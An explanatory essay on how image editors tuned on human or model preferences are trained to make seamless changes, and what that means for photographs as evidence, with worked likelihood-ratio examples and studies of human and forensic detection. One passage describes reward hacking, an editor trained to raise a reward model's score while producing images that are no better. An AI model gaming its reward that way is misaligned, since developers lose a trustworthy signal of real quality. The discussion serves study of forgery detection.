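# AI image editing trained on human preferences and the reliability of photographs as evidence

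## What makes a photograph evidence

AI image editing uses a machine-learning model to change an existing photograph. Many current tools are instruction-based editors. A user uploads a picture and types a request, such as removing a sign or putting the scene in winter, and the model returns what looks like the same photograph with only that change. Developers increasingly tune these models by preference optimization, in which people choose between edited pictures and the model learns to produce more of what they prefer. Often a second model, called a reward model, predicts these choices in people's place. The edits people choose tend to look natural and free of visible flaws.

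Newspapers use photographs as evidence that a crowd gathered, and insurers ask for them before paying for a dented car. In *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, a review of image generators and their misuse, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) say photographs carry this weight because viewers associate them with optical capture, though staging, darkroom work and misleading captions complicated that link long before AI. Since people could always fake photographs, the narrower question about AI editors is whether training them on human approval makes altered photographs harder to detect, and whether photographs in general become worse evidence as a result.

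### The causal account and the testimonial account

On the causal account, a photograph can support a belief about what it shows because the scene itself produces the picture. Light reflects off the objects, passes through a lens and leaves a record on film or a sensor, and nobody's opinion of the scene affects that record. The philosopher Kendall Walton gave the boldest version of this account in *Transparent Pictures* (1984). He held that photographs are transparent, as mirrors and telescopes are, so that a person looking at an old family photograph literally sees dead relatives.

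Cohen and Meskin (2004), in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, find that this view rests on three similarities between photographs and ordinary sight. First, the picture depends on the scene, so if the ancestor had smiled, the photograph would show a smile. Second, this link does not depend on anyone's intentions, whereas a portrait painter has to notice the smile and decide to paint it. Third, the things viewers confuse in photographs tend to really look alike.

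Cohen and Meskin reject the claim that we literally see things through photographs. A mirror's image changes as things move around the viewer, but a photograph of a grandmother stays the same while its owner carries it across the room, so it holds no information about where she is. Edwin Martin objected that a scene causes footprints and seismograms just as mechanically, yet nobody sees through those. Walton replied to him in *Looking Again through Photographs*. The dispute matters little for evidence, because a footprint is good evidence of a foot whether or not anyone sees the foot through it.

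Cohen and Meskin keep an objective, probabilistic link between a photograph and the visible properties of the things in front of the camera. A thermometer carries information about a room in the same way, because the room is much more likely to be at 72°F when the thermometer reads 72 than when it reads something else, whatever anybody believes about thermometers.

In *Photography and Its Epistemic Values*, a reply to a critic, Cohen and Meskin argue that people treat a picture as evidence only if they recognize it as one of a type they believe to be informative. An accurate portrait may hold as much visual information as a snapshot, but viewers discount it because they class it as a painting and know that painters invent. Bird-watchers, however, do treat ornithological illustrations as evidence. The standing of photographs as evidence therefore depends on history and psychology as well as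 optics. An editing tool can damage that standing by breaking the link between one picture and its scene, and also by weakening viewers' belief that photographs in general are informative, including unedited ones.

On the testimonial account, a picture is only as reliable as whoever vouches for it, whether a photographer, a news agency or a witness. Philosophers have mostly applied this account to paintings. Cavedon-Taylor (2013), in *Photographically Based Knowledge*, argued that handmade pictures work like testimony and photographs like perception: viewers believe a photograph by default and withhold belief only when they have a reason to. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, describes Leo von Klenze's 1857 painting of a temple at Agrigento. The painting looked wrong to Rini, who had visited the site, and a photograph showed that the painter had used a viewing angle that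 does not exist. Rini fears that familiarity with fakes will make recordings like that painting, only as reliable as their maker's reputation.

American law first treated photographs as a form of testimony. *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence* (Cheng, 2026) describes the doctrine of "pictorial testimony", under which a witness must vouch that a photograph fairly represents what they are describing, and the court then treats it as an illustration, like a diagram. The evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore wrote in 1904 that such an image is nothing without "a human being's credit to support it". Cheng thinks that while fakes were expensive, it was usually the photograph that made the witness believable. Surveillance cameras later recorded events that no human had watched, and courts added a "silent witness" theory, which admits a picture if the process behind it is shown to be reliable.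 This theory is close to the causal account. If undetectable fakes ever cost nothing, Cheng expects courts to go back to asking who vouches for the picture, and sees no need for new rules.

In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) argues that trust in a photograph rests on a whole practice of taking, processing and publishing pictures, with norms that its members enforce, rather than on a machine or an individual alone. Similarly, people can rely on a thermometer because other people designed and maintained it properly. News agencies are the clearest example. When an agency finds that a picture it has distributed breaks its code, it issues what an article in The Conversation describes as a "kill order", which stops distribution at once. This view explains well why a reader might go on trusting an agency photograph after editing software became common, but it helps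 much less with a picture from an unknown account.

### Evidential weight as a ratio

The evidential weight of a photograph is a likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the photograph is if the event happened than if it did not. Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, used a measure of this kind to argue that deepfakes, realistic videos made with machine learning, reduce the information that videos carry to viewers. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, explain the reasoning with an example about snakes. Bright stripes signal to predators that a coral snake is venomous. Once harmless milk snakes evolve the same stripes, the stripes become weaker evidence of venom, even though the coral snakes have not changed.

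To get from the ratio to a belief, an observer also needs a prior, the probability assigned to the event before seeing the picture. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, use the standard conversion to judge whether a file is authentic, and it works equally well for judging whether an event occurred:

belief after seeing the picture = (ratio × prior) / (ratio × prior + 1 − prior)

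Suppose a photograph shows a mayor taking an envelope in a parking garage, and an observer's prior belief that the handover happened is 10%. If it happened, the chance that such a picture exists is 0.5, since there may not have been a camera nearby. If it did not happen, the chance is 0.001 while convincing fakes are rare and 0.05 once they are easy to make. With rare fakes, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.001, or 500, and the formula gives a belief of 50 / 50.9, or about 98%. With easily made fakes, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.05, or 10, and the belief is only 1 / 1.9, or about 53%. These numbers are illustrative. Real ones would be hard to get because, as Wu and colleagues note, public reporting cannot measure how often people misuse current image generators.

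Even when fakes are easy to make, the photograph is still evidence, because it raises the observer's estimate from 10% to 53%. An observer who already thought the handover 90% likely would still end up near 99%. Easily made fakes therefore do the most harm to photographs of surprising events, which are the events for which people most want a photograph. They also make observers trust genuine photographs less, which helps a guilty mayor who calls a real photograph fake. Legal scholars call this advantage the liar's dividend.

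Cheng makes a similar point with money. People accept banknotes without much inspection because counterfeits are rare, partly because they are difficult to make. Atencia-Linares and Artiga accepted that deepfakes lower the ratio but doubted that the loss was serious, because honest signals in nature survive much mimicry when cheating takes substantial resources or when others punish it. In 2022 they could point out that a convincing deepfake took a graphics processor, editing skill, time and plenty of footage, while a genuine photograph took only a tap on a phone. They knew of one-click apps, but those mostly altered faces.

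That part of their reply is weaker now. Wu and colleagues describe 2026 editors that accept requests in ordinary language, correct their own mistakes over several rounds, and cost little enough for a user to keep trying. The parts about punishment and a shared interest in accurate pictures still hold because they do not depend on the cost of faking, but they do require somebody to notice the fake.

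### Splices, inpainting and regeneration

How a fake can be detected depends on how the faker altered the picture. The oldest method is splicing, which *Deep Image Composition Meets Image Forgery* (2024) defines as cropping a fragment from one image and pasting it into another. The rest of the picture keeps the pixels the camera recorded, but the paste leaves local traces. *Seeing the Edit* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists a seam, a resampling pattern left by resizing the fragment, and a second round of compression. Conventional forensic tools look for a patch that differs from its surroundings in these ways.

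Inpainting fills a marked region of a photograph with newly generated content. *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of inpainted image that look almost identical. In its example, a user marks part of a photograph and types "skis". The software can splice the generated skis into the original, so that only the marked region changes, or it can keep the model's complete output. In the complete output, a person's teeth, sunglasses and beard also differ slightly, although the user did not ask to change them. *DiffusionPrint* (2026), a study of how to locate such edits, explains why. The models work on a compressed numerical version of the picture and then decode all of it back into pixels, so every pixel changes and the noise statistics that older forensic methods rely on disappear.

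An instruction-based editor usually regenerates the whole image, without requiring the user to mark a region. According to Nguyen and colleagues, this largely removes the local traces of an edit and leaves a statistical trace of the editor across the entire picture. Regeneration also creates a problem for the causal account. In a spliced photograph, the unedited parts are still the camera's record of the scene. After regeneration, even those parts are the model's copy of that record. The copy is probably faithful, but a viewer who relies on a small detail in the background is relying on the model as well as the camera.

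The number of altered pixels is a poor measure of how much an edit matters. A local edit can reverse a photograph's meaning while leaving most of the image intact. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), a test set for detectors, accounts for this by pairing edited pictures with their originals. Regenerating an image can change every pixel without changing any fact it shows. Nguyen and colleagues compare a removed warning sign with a swapped dessert. Both are edits, but only the missing sign matters if people believe the picture.

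### Three ways of checking, and the argument against them

A person who doubts a photograph can inspect it for wrong shadows, odd edges or garbled lettering. Forensic software estimates from the file alone whether someone altered or generated the picture, mostly from patterns that people do not see. A third method is to examine provenance, the record of where the image came from and what people did to it. The best-known system, Content Credentials, attaches a signed record to the file. Visual inspection and forensic analysis both test the causal link between scene and picture. Provenance is closer to testimony because its value depends on who signed the record. Wu and colleagues stress that a valid record can document how a file was made without showing that the depicted event took place.

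Checks raise the ratio by removing fakes. Suppose the mayor's photograph appears where fakes are easy to make, but a detector catches nine fakes in ten and never flags a genuine picture. The chance that a false picture exists and passes the check falls from 0.05 to 0.005, so the ratio rises from 10 to 100 and belief recovers from 53% to about 92%. Real detectors also flag some genuine pictures. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva give the example of a tool with a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, which yields a ratio of about 99. If only one picture in a hundred is altered, a picture flagged by this tool is still as likely to be genuine as altered.

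Anyone who thinks the new editors will cost photographs their weight therefore has to show that each safeguard fails. The argument has five premises:

1. Developers train editors toward changes that people cannot see.
2. People therefore miss the changes.
3. Forensic detectors do not make up the loss.
4. Newsroom rules do not make it up either.
5. Nor does provenance.

The conclusion is that photographs lose evidential weight.

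The "therefore" in premise 2 needs evidence, because developers can aim for invisible changes and fall short, and a rater who prefers one edit to another may see flaws in both. Premise 3 is also open, because people judge what they can see, and a model could satisfy them completely while leaving hidden traces in its images. The early figures from Nguyen and colleagues are mixed. They scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random altered image as more likely to be altered than a random genuine one, where 50% is guessing. No publicly released detector scored above 58% on their edits. Detectors they retrained on the same editor's output scored between 93% and 100%, but only between 41% and 70% on a second editor's versions of the same photographs.

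The safeguards in premises 4 and 5 cover only some photographs. An agency's rules bind only its own photographers, and a signed record helps only if it is still attached to the file. The conclusion could easily be true of an anonymous picture on social media but not of one from a wire service.

The argument also relies on an unstated assumption that people make and circulate enough deceptive edits, or let enough through, to raise the chance of a false picture well above 0.001. The ratio will not fall unless they do, and an editor's skill alone does not establish that they do. The conclusion also does not depend on premise 1. If editing became easy enough, photographs would lose weight as evidence even if nobody had trained a model on human preferences, and it would then be wrong to blame preference training.

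## How editing models are trained to make changes look natural

Premise 1 of the argument is that developers train editing models to make changes that people cannot see. Whether this is true depends on what the training rewards, which depends on who judges the edits and what they look for.

Most current editors are diffusion models or closely related flow models. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. Developers add noise to real images in small steps and train a network to remove it. The finished model can then start from pure noise and remove it gradually until a picture appears. An editor does the same thing with the user's photograph and request as extra inputs. It learns from examples that each contain an original image, an instruction and an edited version. At this stage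 the model learns to imitate its examples, which don't show which of two imitations a person would prefer. Preference optimization adds that information.

### From choices to scores

The developer gives the editing model one photograph and one instruction and collects several results, which differ because each starts from different random noise. Annotators compare the results and record which they prefer. If they rank several at once, the ranking gives a preference for every pair, so five ranked edits produce ten pairs.

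The developer then fits a reward model, a network that takes in the original, the instruction and an edited picture and puts out a number. Fitting means adjusting the network until its numbers agree with the recorded choices. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

chance that a person prefers A to B = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

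If edit A scores 2 and edit B scores 1, the chance that an annotator prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. The chance depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 10 and 9 also give 73%, while a gap of 3 gives 95%. The penalty for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the chance the reward model assigned to the annotator's actual choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Fitting the model reduces the total penalty over all pairs.

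An annotator's recorded choice does not include the reason for it. One annotator may pick an edit because the sweater is the right shade of red, and another because the collar blends into the neck, but the data records both choices the same way. Unless the developer asks annotators to rate these qualities separately, nobody can tell from the scores how much of the reward depends on the edit looking seamless.

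### Training the editor against the scores

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *HIVE*, an early system from Salesforce and Stanford, wrote down the objective that much later work shares in some form. The tuned editor should maximize

average reward − η × (distance from the original editor)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the tuned editor's pictures become less like those of the editor it started from, and η sets how heavily that distance is penalized. Developers include the penalty because a reward model only approximates human judgment. An editor trained too hard to raise the score can produce pictures that score well but look no better, which Lamba and colleagues call reward hacking.

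The objective has an exact solution:

new probability of an edit ∝ old probability × e^(reward / η)

Suppose the original editor was equally likely to produce two edits that score 2 and 1. With η at 1, the tuned editor produces the better one 2.7 times as often. With η at 0.25, it does so 55 times as often. An edit that only 73% of people would prefer can thus be produced almost always instead of the other. But tuning multiplies the original probability of each edit, so the tuned editor still cannot make an edit that the original could never make. Zhang and colleagues report this limit in practice, finding that human feedback did not help where every output of the untuned model was wrong in the same way.

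Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It relies on the fact that the solution above also works backwards. Anyone who knows how much more often the tuned editor makes a given edit than the original did can work out the reward that would have caused the change. DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry formula:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (gain of A − gain of B)))

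The gain of an edit is the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and β plays the same role as η. Training on the recorded pairs widens the gap in gain between winners and losers. Computing the probability of a whole picture is impractical for a diffusion model, so image versions of DPO instead measure how accurately the model removes noise from each of the two edits.

The effect of DPO depends on the preference pairs used. *VIBE* (2026), an instruction-based editor, was trained on three kinds. The first paired the model's higher-scoring outputs with its lower-scoring ones, and the second paired a proprietary editor's outputs with the model's own. The third used instructions that differed only in fine details, with each resulting picture preferred under its own instruction and rejected under the other. This third kind can teach the model only to follow instructions,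 because each picture is preferred once and rejected once, however well the edit is blended.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers first used on language models, keeps the reward model but needs no stored pairs. *Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing* (2026) describes the procedure for image editing. The editor makes a group of attempts at the same request, and a reward model scores each one. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely, while capping the size of each update and applying a KL penalty like HIVE's. Flow models need one more step, according to *HP-Edit* (2026), a framework for tuning editors on human preferences. They normally turn a given noise pattern into the same picture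 every time, so developers add randomness during generation to get varied attempts.

If four attempts score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.11. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives about +1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. Scores of 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.87 give the same four results, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. If all four attempts carry out the request and differ only in how well they hide a join, everything the editor learns from that group comes from the joins, however little weight seamlessness has in the score.

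The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, describes using DPO for most of the preference training, then GRPO for a smaller, finer stage. Several 2026 projects instead use DiffusionNFT, which also compares each attempt with its group's average, then trains the model toward the better attempts and away from the worse ones.

### What annotators have judged since 2023

For HIVE, annotators ranked an editor's outputs for 3,600 combinations of image and instruction. They ranked the outputs overall and did not separately rate how natural each edit looked. When three annotators voted on each of 1,000 test instructions, HIVE won about 25% more votes than the same model without human feedback. But editors at that time often failed to make the requested change, and HIVE's success rate at adding an object was only 28.7%, up from 23.5%. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that the tuned model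 more often left unrelated parts of the picture unchanged. They argued that people prefer selective edits and that earlier training had ignored this.

The next large collection, *EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), separated the reasons for a preference. It contains more than 200,000 preference pairs from trained annotators. The researchers had six editing models produce twelve candidates for each of 9,557 combinations of image and instruction, then sampled seven for scoring. Annotators gave each sampled candidate two marks from 1 to 4.

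The mark for instruction following covered whether the edit had the right meaning, was complete and avoided unrequested changes. The mark for visual quality covered overall appeal, physical plausibility (such as correct shadows), and freedom from blur, distortion and seams. A 2 meant that the edit was obvious and unnatural. A 3 meant that close inspection might reveal a small fault, such as a shadow slightly off. The guidelines describe a 4 with the sentence "The edit is undetectable and appealing." This wording is the clearest support for premise 1 in any of these annotation schemes.

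Annotators agreed less about visual quality than about instruction following, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60 for the first and 0.67 for the second, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some pairs tied overall because one edit followed the instruction better and the other looked better. Wu, Jiang and colleagues included each of these pairs in the training data twice, with opposite winners, so that the reward model would learn that one strength can offset the other. They also shrank every training image to 448 × 448 pixels. A flaw visible only by zooming in may well disappear at that size, in which case the reward model cannot penalize it.

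In *EditScore*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used human preferences only to test reward models, not to train them. Pairs of experts discussed five edits at a time and ranked them on how well they followed the prompt, how well they preserved what should not change, and overall quality, which produced 3,072 preference pairs. The EditScore model was trained on scores from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which rated each edit for semantic consistency (following the prompt and preserving the rest of the image) and perceptual quality (photorealism and the absence of artifacts). The final score is the square root of the product of the two ratings, so a conspicuous flaw lowers it sharply. An edit rated 9 for consistency and 4 for quality gets 6, the same as an edit rated 6 for both.

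By October 2026 the two approaches had merged. In *CheckDistill* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a project at Alibaba's shopping platforms, people compared pairs of edits and chose the one they preferred. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash then wrote a checklist for each request and scored every candidate from 0 to 9 on instruction following, preservation of the edited object's other attributes, preservation of everything else in the picture, and perceptual quality. The team discarded candidates whose machine scores contradicted the human choices.

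Gemini judged perceptual quality from the edited picture without the original, much as someone who came across it online would. It was told to check sharpness, artifacts and misaligned compositing, deformed people or objects, consistency of lighting and perspective, and "edge blending and overall realism". In the final reward, Cai and colleagues raised the combined score for obedience and preservation to the power 0.8 and the quality score to the power 0.2. Improving quality from 5 to 9 therefore adds about 12% to the reward, while the same improvement in the combined score adds 60%.

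Their training also skips any group of attempts whose scores average above 8 with almost no spread. The editing model therefore doesn't improve further on edits that the reward model scores this way, even if a careful person could still spot them.

Other 2026 projects weigh the criteria differently. *R²LR* (2026), a reward model from November, started from a large model's scores, anchored by 20,000 examples that people had scored. Its reward gives equal weight to use of a reference image, adherence to the request, preservation and quality. For *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026), a benchmark, expert annotators emphasized adherence and visual consistency, and kept a pair only if all five reviewers agreed on the winner.

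### Pico-Banana-400K

Qian, Bocek-Rivele and colleagues (2025), in *Pico-Banana-400K*, describe a public collection from Apple that shows in detail how a preference for seamless edits gets into training data. They took real photographs from OpenImages, a public library, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write an instruction for each. Google's Nano Banana editor carried it out. Gemini 2.5 Pro then gave the result a score from 0 to 1, under a prompt that set four weights:

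- Instruction compliance, 40%: the edit does what the user requested.
- Seamlessness, 25%: the edit looks natural, with no artifacts or blending problems, and the light and perspective are right.
- Preservation, 20%: unrelated parts of the picture stay the same.
- Technical quality, 15%: sharpness, color and exposure are good.

An edit that scored above about 0.7 counted as a success. After a failure, Nano Banana tried again, up to three attempts in all. If a later attempt succeeded, the team paired it with the earlier failure to make a preference example. The collection includes about 56,000 of these examples and 258,000 successful single edits, and cost about $100,000 in total.

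Suppose a user asks an editor to remove the envelope and a wall-mounted security camera from the photograph of the mayor in the parking garage. The first attempt removes both but leaves a smear on the wall and a badly drawn hand. The second removes the envelope perfectly but leaves part of the camera. The scores below are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Obedient edit | Seamless edit |
|---|---|---|---|
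| Instruction compliance | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Seamlessness | 0.25 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Preservation | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Technical quality | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Weighted score | | 0.69 | 0.845 |

The edit that did everything the user asked scores just below the threshold and goes into the collection as a failure, while the seamless edit becomes the preferred example. The seamless edit would still have passed, with a score of 0.745, if its marks for preservation and technical quality had been as low as the other edit's.

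Under these weights, seamlessness alone is also not enough to pass. An editor that returned the photograph untouched would earn full marks on everything except compliance, and its score of 0.60 would fail. An edit with no marks for seamlessness and full marks elsewhere would score 0.75, enough to pass, but visible artifacts would probably lower its technical marks too. In practice the two main criteria, compliance and seamlessness, overlap. One of Gemini's instructions is for a slimmer computer monitor that casts realistic shadows and "integrates seamlessly with the desk", so a badly blended monitor would also fail to follow the instruction.

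Human judgment shapes this process only indirectly. People wrote some sample instructions, which a language model imitated to produce short versions of the requests, but Gemini 2.5 Pro decided which edits passed. When Luo and colleagues compared several leading proprietary models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with their experts, the models picked the same winner in roughly 70% to 75% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Training on such a collection therefore pulls an editor toward edits that Gemini rates as seamless, which overlap with those people find seamless but are not identical to them. Qian and colleagues left training experiments to future work, so their collection shows what they were aiming for, but its effect on editors was not measured. Forensic researchers have since trained detectors on these edits.

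### How common preference training is

*The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which introduced an attack called BadReward, surveyed 14 prominent text-to-image models released since mid-2023 for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which it defines to include DPO and GRPO. Developers reported this training for five models and did not report it for another five, while four were unclear. The five with reported training were Qwen-Image, Seedream 4.0, HunyuanImage 3.0, Z-Image Turbo and LongCat-Image, all from Chinese companies. No developer had reported such training before May 2025, but every model with a public technical report since August 2025 included it.

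The survey covers text-to-image models, so it is indirect evidence about editors, although several of the models also edit. The four unclear cases are Google's Imagen 4 and Gemini 3 Pro Image, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, and Black Forest Labs' Flux.2. Proprietary models of this kind also tend to be the strongest editors. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 58 editing systems in October 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst came first. So for some of the most capable editors, premise 1 is inferred from what their competitors publish.

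Developers who publish are fairly open about their aims. The report on *JoyAI-Image* (2026), a model that both understands and edits pictures, lists "consistency, naturalness" and general usability as the goals of its last training stage. Its developers found that when general-purpose models rate naturalness, their ratings often disagree with human preferences. They therefore had Gemini 3 Flash write a caption for the picture the user wanted, then scored the edit against that caption using HPSv3, a reward model trained on more than a million human choices between generated images.

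Public voting sites collect another kind of human preference. On GenAI-Arena, for example, visitors compare two models' results and vote for one. Like a ranking in HIVE, a vote there does not record whether someone chose an edit because it was hard to notice, followed the instruction, or looked attractive.

### What seamlessness is and is not

An edit is seamless if a viewer finds nothing unnatural or visibly flawed in the finished picture. The training schemes above often combine seamlessness with other qualities that affect a photograph's reliability as evidence in different ways.

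An edit can make a picture more attractive but easier to detect. Adding golden evening light to a photograph of a parking garage, for example, may make it more pleasant to look at but reveal the edit, because the shadows no longer fit the lamps. EditReward's top mark requires an edit to be both undetectable and appealing, so an undetectable change to a dull photograph could lose marks for dullness. JoyAI-Image measures naturalness with HPSv3, which compares the edit with a caption and never with the original photograph, so it may also reward a generally pleasing picture more than a well-hidden change.

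Photorealism is whether a picture looks like a photograph. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, the result of a request for a watercolor of a hamster in a knitted sock scores 9 out of 9 for perceptual quality, although nobody would take it for a photograph. A photorealistic car, on the other hand, looks wrong in a street scene if it casts no shadow. Many of the 35 edit types in Pico-Banana-400K, such as turning a person into a toy figure, have no bearing on photographic evidence, but others clearly do, including object removal, which has more than 15,000 examples.

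An edit is faithful to its source if everything outside the request stays as it was, which only someone with the original can check. Regeneration can change other details without making anything look wrong, as in Mareen and colleagues' skiing example. For a viewer who relies on the background, this is worse than a visible flaw, which would at least warn them. Training for faithfulness protects such viewers, but it also helps forgers, because a background that matches other photographs of the scene gives investigators less to find.

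Undetectability is the strongest property, and it depends on the method of detection. An edit that escapes a casual glance may still be detected under magnification, by forensic software, or by comparison with the original. EditReward's annotators could not test whether edits were undetectable even to the human eye, because they had to know the request to rate instruction following, and so knew that the picture had been edited and roughly where. When they marked an edit as undetectable, they were estimating what an uninformed viewer would notice. Measuring that would require viewers who do not know which pictures are genuine.

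In Gemini's prompt for Pico-Banana-400K, the compliance criterion covers whether the requested changes are "clearly visible", and the seamlessness criterion covers whether artifacts are visible. The ideal edit is therefore obvious to someone comparing it with the original but unnoticeable to someone who sees only the edited image. Qian and colleagues dropped brightness and contrast adjustments from their collection, partly because the results often differed too little from the source to be useful for training.

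### Do developers aim for changes that people cannot see?

The natural objection to premise 1 is that raters care more about whether an edit follows the instruction and looks good than about whether it is invisible. The weights seem to support this. Pico-Banana-400K gives compliance a weight of 40% and seamlessness 25%, and CheckDistill gives perceptual quality an exponent of only 0.2. JoyAI-Image's reward stays low whenever an edit fails to follow the instruction, however consistent the rest of the picture is.

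A reward for seamless edits has to be paired with a strong reward for following instructions. Otherwise the editor would learn to return the photograph unchanged, since that is the easiest way to make an undetectable edit. Developers also count restraint as part of following instructions, and an editor that changes only what it must gives viewers less to notice. EditReward's instruction-following score covers unrequested changes, and the two kinds of preservation make up 60% of CheckDistill's combined score.

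The weights also don't show which edits training pushes hardest to look seamless, because a method that compares attempts with one another responds only to the differences between them. Yang and colleagues found that recent editors already produce plausible, consistent pictures but struggle to work out what a complicated instruction requires, and that the best system got only 56.6% of their test cases right. On requests like those, attempts differ mainly in how well they follow the instruction, so differences in reward mainly reflect that. Removing an object is much simpler. Nano Banana succeeded at it 83% of the time in Pico-Banana-400K, and Qian and colleagues trace typical failures on this kind of edit to accidental changes nearby and to drifting color or texture. The remaining differences between attempts are therefore mostly in how clean the result looks. Training probably pushes hardest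 toward seamlessness on simple edits, including the removal of a person or a sign, which are also among the most useful for deception.

The objection is stronger when it concerns beauty. Qwen-Image's developers chose clear, detailed, bright and photorealistic pictures for the supervised stage before preference training. Many photographs that serve as evidence are dim and blurred, and a model that favors bright, detailed pictures may improve them in ways that reveal the edit. Researchers have also found color and style biases in reward models.

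Published results suggest that preference training has so far changed seamlessness only slightly. Wu, Jiang and colleagues used their reward model to pick the best 20,000 of 46,000 training examples and fine-tuned an open editor, Step1X-Edit, on them. GPT-4o scored the edits out of 10 on a standard benchmark. Semantic consistency rose from 7.13 to 7.85, while perceptual quality fell from 7.00 to 6.93. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen's editor directly against their reward, and its perceptual quality on the same benchmark rose from 7.95 to 8.04. UniWorld-Qwen-Image-Edit, another team's version of that editor tuned with a different reward, scored 7.88, slightly below the untuned original. These scores mix seamlessness with other aspects of quality, and they come from models, so they could miss improvements that people would see.

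Premise 1 therefore holds in a weaker form. Developers who publish their methods train editors to make changes in which a judge, usually another model, finds no visible flaw, but this is one of several goals, and measured success has been modest. It is also hard to credit this result to preference optimization alone. The 258,000 successful edits in Pico-Banana-400K passed the same test for seamlessness, so a developer who only trained an editor to imitate them would still be teaching it to hide its changes.

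## How well people notice AI edits

Premise 2 is that people miss AI edits because developers train AI editors to hide them. Testing it requires measuring both how often people recognize edited photographs as edited and how often they mistake genuine ones for edited. The second rate matters because a viewer who called every photograph edited would catch every edit without being able to tell the two kinds apart.

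### Hand-made edits

People were already poor at noticing edits before AI editors existed. Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2017), in *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, tested this with photographs that Nightingale had altered by hand in GIMP, a free image editor. Each participant saw ten photographs online, half of them altered, with no time limit. Some alterations were plausible, such as whiter teeth or an extra boat on a river. Others were physically impossible, such as a face lit from the opposite side to the rest of the scene.

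In the first of two experiments, 707 people caught 60% of the altered photographs and wrongly suspected 28% of the genuine ones. In the second, 659 people caught 65% but wrongly suspected 42% of the genuine ones. On 18% of the altered photographs in the second experiment, participants correctly reported a change but pointed to the wrong part of the picture. Such answers would be of little use to a court or a newspaper, which usually needs to know whether a particular detail is real.

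### Inpainted photographs

*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) reports a similar test with AI inpainting. In that test, 153 people in ten countries each judged 20 single images as real or AI-edited, without feedback or a time limit. Some of the edited images were the model's complete output. In others, the researchers had restored the original pixels outside the edited region.

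Participants correctly classified 71.6% of the real photographs, 63.8% of the complete outputs and 56.2% of the restored images. They called only 28.4% of the real photographs edited, so they were about twice as likely to call a restored image edited as a real one. That 28.4% is a better baseline for the restored images than the 50% implied by Nebioglu and colleagues' description of the result as close to guessing.

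Psychologists combine the two figures into a score called d′, which is 0 for someone who is guessing and rises as they tell the two kinds of picture apart more reliably. It was 0.92 for the complete outputs and 0.73 for the restored images, compared with 0.80 and 0.56 in the two experiments with hand-made edits. People therefore detected AI inpainting about as well as edits made by hand in GIMP, although the photographs were different. The three inpainting models date from 2022 and 2023, so edits made with current tools may be harder to detect.

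Restoring the original pixels outside the edited area made edits harder for people to notice, mostly in pictures with faces. Nebioglu and colleagues looked separately at edits that did not touch the most eye-catching part of the picture. For these edits, restoring the pixels cut the share that people caught from 70.6% to 55.1% on portraits, from 61.7% to 56.5% on street scenes, and only from 57.9% to 57.3% on indoor scenes without faces. The inpainting models had slightly distorted faces they were not asked to change, and people noticed. Instruction-based editors that regenerate the whole image can leave the same clue, but it should become rarer because many developers now include rewards for preservation. Restoring the original pixels reduced the performance of forensic detectors much more than that of people.

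Suppose the photograph of the mayor taking an envelope appears where fakes are easy to make, so that an observer who accepts it without inspection is 53% confident that the handover happened. People who inspect a genuine picture judge it genuine 71.6% of the time, and they mistake a fake in which only the edited region differs for a genuine picture 43.8% of the time. If the picture looks genuine to the observer, the likelihood ratio rises from 10 to about 16 and confidence rises to 64%. If it looks edited, the ratio falls to about 5 and confidence to 36%. Inspection helps, but much less than the hypothetical detector that caught nine fakes in ten, which raised confidence to 92%.

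### Noticing an edit and judging it fake

A viewer can miss an edit by never looking at it, or by looking at it and accepting it as real. In *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (August 2026), Deng tracked people's eyes to distinguish these two failures. Each of 59 people viewed 60 photographs and judged whether AI had modified them. FLUX.1 Fill, an inpainting model, had altered most of the photographs. The edits covered either 5–10% or 25–40% of the image, and either suited the scene or did not. In one photograph, the model replaced a dog with a cat or a toaster, and a bed with a leather ottoman or a surfboard. GPT-4o screened out badly rendered edits so that people would not detect an edit by its poor quality alone.

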